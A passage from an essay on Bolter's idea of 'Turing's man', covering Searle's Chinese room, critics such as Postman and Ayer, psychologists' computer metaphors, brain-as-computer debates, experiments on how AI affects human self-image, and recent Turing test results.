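Still, a hidden mechanism is different from a hidden wish, and Turkle's hopes faded. In her 1995 book *Life on the Screen*, as quoted by Elon University, she feared that the newer programs might try to include emotion "but leave it diminished". By 2002 she had stopped expecting the likeness between the two theories to revive psychoanalysis. She thought analysts should instead study people's attachments to their machines. One user, for example, said that when his Palm, a handheld organiser, crashed, "it was like a death".

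### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had attacked the computer metaphor with a different argument, which Bolter used to show how far apart philosophers and programmers were. Searle imagines a flawless program that reads a story in Chinese and answers questions about it in idiomatic Chinese. He then replaces the computer with an English speaker who knows no Chinese. This person applies all the program's rules, written in English, by hand, and may even memorise them. The answers are as good as the program's, though slow. But the person still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so following the rules can't be enough for understanding.

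Searle argues more generally that simulating something is not the same as duplicating it. A simulated fire burns nothing and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, so he saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand. But some simulations do duplicate what they imitate. A computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill does add up the bill. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle needs the example of the person in the room to show that it is like rain.

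Bolter judged Searle right by the standards of analytic philosophy, which analyses concepts and defines terms, but he doubted that this would matter. Programmers count a machine as knowing Chinese if it turns Chinese questions into sensible Chinese answers, and Searle had granted that a machine could do this. As more people came to work by trial and error and to judge by results, proponents of artificial intelligence might win the debate by "refusing to engage" their opponents on their own ground. Philosophers from Socrates to Descartes had recast the question of what knowledge is, and technologists might now do the same. Bolter thought their answer, that knowledge is the manipulation of symbols by formal rules, would be "wholly unsatisfactory to analytic philosophers".

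That prediction failed at once, at least in part, because Ayer was a famous analytic philosopher. He wrote in his review that he didn't know where to look for a criterion of understanding other than the ability to pass something like Turing's test. It made no difference to him that people program computers, since people also teach children to speak and to weigh evidence. Ayer felt he was disposing of the problem too easily, and he was less sure about feelings than about intelligence. But his review shows that argument could win some philosophers over to the operational view.

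Postman took Searle's side. He took up Bolter's definition of human beings as information processors and saw it as "metaphor gone mad". In his account, people first say that humans are like machines in some respects, then that humans are little else but machines, then that humans are machines, and finally that machines are human. His example is the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that even thermostats have beliefs. When Searle asked which beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy listed three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine.

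Postman is right that the first step doesn't justify the rest, but he offers little argument that machines can never understand, beyond calling it a "plain fact" that human mental life is unique and rooted in biology. Early in the book, he says that every technology is both a burden and a blessing, and admits that people accuse him of seeing only the burdens. He does little to answer that criticism in his chapter on computers. One of the few blessings he mentions there is that the computer might become a new kind of book and enrich literature, an idea he credits to Bolter.

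### Using the computer as a tool

Bolter advised against both "complete rejection" and "blind acceptance" of the metaphor. He thought people should ask where the comparison is apt and where it fails. He called the computer an imperfect mirror of human nature, one that enlarges the abilities most like information processing and shrinks the others. He also expected the neglect of deep motives to provoke people to describe those motives afresh, much as the Romantics had responded to the industrial revolution. He warned that such a reaction would be sterile without some knowledge of technology and some sympathy for it.

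Bolter had little faith in resistance. An engineer who refused to build microprocessors for cruise missiles might deserve admiration, he wrote, but others would take his place and the arms race would go on. The reviewer in Streven objected that this was dubious binary logic, which gives a 1 to any act with an immediate useful effect and a 0 to everything else. It is odd that Bolter judges a matter of conscience by its results, as he says Turing's man would.

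Bolter wanted people to treat the computer as a tool. He agreed with the mathematician John Kemeny that it is more efficient to make a human being the computer's partner than to spend years teaching the machine a skill that doesn't suit it. Ziman called the same programme "synthetic intelligence", a phrase he put in quotation marks and probably took from Bolter. In it, a person directs the machine and draws on its vast knowledge, instant recall and tireless logic. Ziman was more hopeful than Bolter about the effect on character. He argued that as computers come to think more like scientists, scientists have less need to think like computers, so the next generation might be freer than any before it to use its imagination.

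*Alles veilig* raises an awkward question about this advice. Bolter wanted historians and other humanists to take up computers and so win Turing's men over to a different way of thinking, but the humanists could become Turing's men themselves. By his own theory, long and intimate work with computers tends to produce such people. His best answer might have been his own example, since he had a degree in computer science and still felt the loss of depth.

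## Whether people came to see themselves this way

Ayer complained that Bolter sometimes wrote as if everybody had already become a Turing's man, and offered himself in The New York Review of Books as an exception. He accepted Turing's test as a criterion of understanding and didn't deny that a Turing machine might be an adequate model of the brain, yet he called himself "too old to be one of Turing's men". His example suggests that someone can accept most of the theory without adopting the self-image.

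The best way to test Bolter's claim would be to follow two similar groups for years, one of them working programmers, and ask both how they picture their own minds. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence is less direct and comes from psychologists' theories, descriptions of the brain, and experiments on people who have just read about AI or watched it work.

### Psychologists and their computers

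In *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors* (1983), Gentner and Grudin examined the first issue of the journal Psychological Review for about every tenth year from 1894 to 1975. In 68 articles, they found 265 comparisons between the mind and something that isn't mental. Early articles described ideas as struggling with one another like animals or moving about in space. Eighty comparisons liken the mind to a system of interacting parts, such as a switchboard or an equation, but only five of those date from 1894 to 1915. By the end of the period, systems had become the most common kind of comparison, and computers the most common kind of system. The sample is small and comes from one journal, but the trend matches the one Bolter described.

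In *From Tools to Theories*, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that scientists draw new theories from tools they already use in their daily work, and that colleagues who use the same tools accept those theories more readily. His main example was statistics. Experimental psychologists took up statistical tests between 1940 and 1955, and were soon describing the mind as a statistician. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people work out the causes of events by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a test that about 70% of experimental articles already used. Gigerenzer also mentions the argument that the universe came to look like a clock after clocks had become indispensable to astronomers. That would explain why clocks impressed astronomers in particular, which Bolter's history of the clock does not.

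Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, apply the same idea to computers. Simon, an American social scientist, wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs with Allen Newell. In the summer of 1954 he learned to program an IBM 701, and then began to think of people and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. Other psychologists took much longer. In 1965–66 the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. A report from the centre advised readers on how to get the better of a computer "without actually ripping out its wires". In 1969 the centre still used the machine to run experiments, not to simulate thinking. Psychologists widely accepted this view of people only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

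This is probably the best evidence for Bolter's claim that close work with computers changes how people think about the mind. Persuasion alone had achieved little. From about 1961 Simon and Newell had government money for computer simulation at what became Carnegie-Mellon University. They told their younger colleagues that simulation was the future of psychology, but most of them stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared. Simon himself found Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account of the delay convincing.

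Bolter would have had to amend his account somewhat, though. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, argue that people need only practical familiarity with a tool, not a sophisticated understanding of it. A psychologist who runs experiments on a desktop computer may never have heard of a Turing machine. Their position falls somewhere between that of Bolter, who emphasised intimate work with computers, and that of Weizenbaum, who thought the metaphor depended on vague ideas.

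Simon had a different reservation, which he described to Gigerenzer and Goldstein as "chicken and egg." He wrote that only people already trying to describe human beings as information processors could have thought of using a computer in this way. He had been studying how people make decisions in organisations, and had worked on a large study of an Air Force early-warning station.

The computer's history also suggests that influence ran in both directions, and people may recognise themselves in computers partly because the inventors of computers had copied people at work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing enormous mathematical tables so that 70 or 80 unskilled people only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage then designed machines to replace such workers. Simon and Newell first tried out their program for proving theorems without a machine, with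 Simon's wife, children and students each playing the part of one subroutine.

The dates don't settle the matter. According to Gigerenzer (2015), in *Computers*, Apple began selling personal computers in 1977, by which time the psychologists Gentner and Grudin studied were already using computer metaphors. Those psychologists may have been early users of large computers, or the decline of behaviourism may have made psychologists more interested in both mental processes and computers. Psychologists also need not see themselves in terms of the theories they hold at work. One who writes about "retrieval from storage" may not think of her memories of her mother that way.

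### Metaphor or theory?

Bolter denied that artificial intelligence had a scientific model of the mind. In physics, he argued, the equations are the model. A physicist may compare an electric current to water in a pipe, but the comparison only helps to explain the equations, which he can work on with pencil and paper. The specialist in artificial intelligence starts with the computer in mind, and his theory is unconvincing without it. Bolter concluded that the whole project of artificial intelligence rested on "a technological metaphor rather than a scientific model".

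Simon rejected the word "metaphor" in his reply to a paper that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had subtitled "Birth of a Metaphor". His reply also applies to Bolter, though he wasn't addressing him. Simon argued that programs that simulate human thought are psychological theories in the same sense that differential equations are theories in physics. Those equations describe how a system changes from one moment to the next, and a program describes a mind in much the same way.

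His program EPAM, which simulated memorising, shows what he meant. EPAM learns one thing at a time, so the amount it learns is roughly proportional to the time it spends. If people work the same way, someone who memorises ten words in five minutes should memorise about twenty in ten minutes. An experimenter can test this prediction and may find that the theory is wrong, whereas no such test can show whether an electric current is like water.

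Simon was right that a program can be a theory, but his account of EPAM's origin supports Bolter. Computers do one thing after another, Simon explained, so "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He attributed a feature of the machine to the mind before he had evidence that it was there. A theory that begins this way may still be true, but the psychologist then has to be careful not to test it only with data that suit the machine.

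The theory succeeded less completely than Simon himself had forecast. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would be programs, or statements about programs, and a computer would be world chess champion. The first prediction failed, and the second was thirty years early: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by searching through vast numbers of moves, whereas Simon had expected programs to use the rules of thumb of human experts. It was a major engineering achievement, but it explained very little about how Kasparov thinks. Bolter had said that artificial intelligence imitates the visible results of thought without regard to their causes, and this describes Deep Blue much better than it describes EPAM.

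### Is the brain a computer?

Bolter's subject was the mind. He thought the digital computer was a poor model of the brain, with its complex chemistry and dense connections, and he noted that most artificial intelligence specialists had given up that comparison by the mid-1950s. Neuroscientists kept using it and still disagree about what it means. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends a literal reading. In the title of an article from the same period, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap called the debate useless and "a matter of semantics".

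Whether the brain is a computer depends a good deal on what the word means. The brain isn't much like a box with a processor, a separate memory and a stored program, but it has a much better claim if a computer is any physical system that computes. Showing that the brain is literally a computer in this broad sense wouldn't do much to support the idea of Turing's man, though. Some computers are analog, which means they work with continuous quantities such as electrical potential. An analog brain would be a computer without the separate cells and steps from which Bolter derived so much of his portrait.

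Baria and Cross, in *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), point out that people use the metaphor in both directions. Neuroscientists argue over whether the brain is a computer, while technologists explain AI to the public by saying that the computer is a brain. An engineer may explain a computer's memory by comparing it to human memory, and a psychologist may do the reverse. A listener who hears both can easily feel that each confirms the other, though neither has offered any evidence, and this is enough to produce Postman's slide from "humans are like machines" to "machines are human".

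People describe the brain in many ways. *The Brain is…* (2025), a survey of the biomedical literature, lists the computer or information processor alongside a prediction machine, a dynamic system, an organ rich in cholesterol and an organ that uses a lot of energy. *Responsible Reporting*, a study of news about brain scans, ranks six metaphors by how often they appeared, and the brain as a "functional device" came fifth. Journalists more often treated the brain as physical stuff with centres and buttons, or as a little person who is chatty or bossy.

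Computer language may be more common than these rankings suggest, because some of it no longer sounds like a metaphor. For example, the news study filed under physical stuff a report that London taxi drivers "store" the city's map in their heads. *The brain as an agentic system* analyses statements about improving the brain with drugs and devices. It describes a general picture of the brain as a system with inputs and outputs, and attributes that picture partly to the computer. This attribution is only a plausible guess, since biologists and control engineers also talk about systems. The computer has clearly become an ordinary way to describe the brain, but it is far from the only one.

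### What contact with AI does to people

Experiments come closer to Bolter's subject, how people see themselves. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked whether news about AI changes what people regard as human. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed twenty attributes. Humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having desires, feeling love and being moral, seemed distinctively human, and a survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential.

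These readers were moving away from Turing's man. Love, desire and belief are close to what Bolter meant by depth, so the shift may be the reaction against the computer that he had predicted. Santoro and Monin had expected the readers to downgrade logic and memory, but they didn't. The readers still saw processing information as part of being human, and put more weight on everything else.

Santoro and Monin found the same pattern in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They collected their data before ChatGPT made such programs familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. Reading one article is also very different from "intimate and prolonged" work with a computer. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that everyone was becoming a Turing's man, but little can be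 concluded from them about programmers.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed 195 people a video of a humanoid robot called Atlas either dancing or doing parkour, and described it to everyone as a rescue robot. People who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsules and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, against 2.64 in the other group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium.

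A second experiment, with 451 people, measured how they saw human beings in general. The questions asked, among other things, whether a person would be superficial, with "no depth", or "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores meant a less human picture:

| Description of the robot | Robot dancing | Robot doing parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Also sees infrared and X-rays | 2.83 | 3.16 |

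Kim and McGill explain the first row by saying that when a robot seems fairly human, people include it in their idea of what humans are like, and that idea becomes more machine-like. A robot with X-ray vision is too strange to be included, so people seem more human by contrast.

Bolter feared this loss of depth, but he expected computers to change people's self-image by calculating and following rules. Kim and McGill found that a machine had this effect when it seemed to have emotional abilities, and that cognitive ability alone was not enough. The effect was also modest. Even the highest score in the table is below the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant still leaned towards rejecting the description.

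Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after they read answers written by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Afterwards, people rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly but considered those abilities less uniquely human. This needn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because a trait such as breathing can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. People could come to value feelings more while becoming less sure that only humans have them.

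How much of a mind people see in AI depends on how researchers ask. In the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs concluded from eleven experiments that people often credit AI with some ability to act and to feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), however, people rated AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and they rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. People who think this are unlikely to see themselves as the same sort of thing as ChatGPT, even if they use it often.

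### From processor to medium

Bolter's interests moved away from Turing's man. In 1984 he had predicted that people would soon regard computers as "a full-fledged medium of verbal and visual communication", and most of his later work was about computers as a medium. He and Michael Joyce created Storyspace, a program for writing hypertext, in which readers follow links between pieces of text in whatever order they choose. *Writing Space* treated hypertext as a new form of writing. In *Remediation* (1999), he and Richard Grusin distinguished between media that people look through, like a window, and media that draw attention to themselves.

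In his 2016 interview Bolter admitted that he did not see the importance of the Web until well into the 1990s and was also late to notice social media. The literary hypertext culture he had hoped for "never happened".

His change of subject may help explain why there are fewer Turing's men than he expected. Bolter's theory was about people who work with the computer as a machine, for example by writing programs or running simulations. Hundreds of millions of people now have intimate and prolonged contact with computers, but most of them use computers to read, watch videos and talk to their friends. Someone who spends four hours a day on a phone sees messages and pictures, and probably has little reason to think in terms of states, rules and stored symbols.

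### The forecasts of 1984

Bolter thought Turing's prediction for the year 2000 would probably fail, and it did. Ayer agreed on practical grounds. He thought a machine would have to combine encyclopedic knowledge with "a stock of cunning", and he doubted engineers could supply both in time.

Programs passed the test about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the human. People chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Of the two baseline programs, they chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, 23%. GPT-4o could draw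 on far more information than ELIZA but did no better, which seems to support Ayer's point about cunning.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that AI has passed only "a very simple version of the test", in which the human participants don't perform well. A longer conversation with an expert questioner would be harder. But the test Bolter described had a five-minute limit, and machines now pass that version.

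Bolter also wrote that it would be "a long time" before a home computer could read The New York Times and give a reliable summary. He was right about that too, though such a vague prediction was unlikely to be wrong. Chatbots can now summarise a whole newspaper in seconds, but they still get some things wrong.

Bolter also predicted that the metaphor of the human being as an information processor would spread whether or not the programs succeeded. Psychologists did adopt it during the decades when no program could pass Turing's test. The programs' success may even hinder its spread, since Santoro and Monin's readers put more emphasis on what machines lack after reading about what machines can do.

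Bolter expected the culture eventually to absorb the computer metaphor, and psychologists largely have. Gigerenzer and Goldstein remark that cognition is now taken to be computation, and ask, "What else could it be?" Bolter also expected artificial intelligence to lose its messianic quality in the process, but it has not. The leading AI companies openly aim to build machines that surpass people at almost everything, which is at least as ambitious as Minsky's new species.

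Bolter thought that another technology would one day replace the computer and supply new metaphors, and that his own essay would then seem as quaint as La Mettrie's. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* makes a similar argument about the brain. It quotes Searle's list of earlier comparisons, including Leibniz's to a mill and Freud's to hydraulic systems, and argues that there is no reason to think we have finally found the right one.

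Past comparisons have failed, which is a good reason for caution. But a computer, unlike a mill, can imitate other machines, as Bolter himself emphasised, so the next metaphor may be a new kind of program. Something like this has already happened with neural networks. Engineers took the idea from brain cells and run the networks on digital computers, and some scientists now describe the brain as a machine for making predictions. The rule-following program that Bolter knew has become less influential as a picture of the mind, though the computer is still the leading technology.
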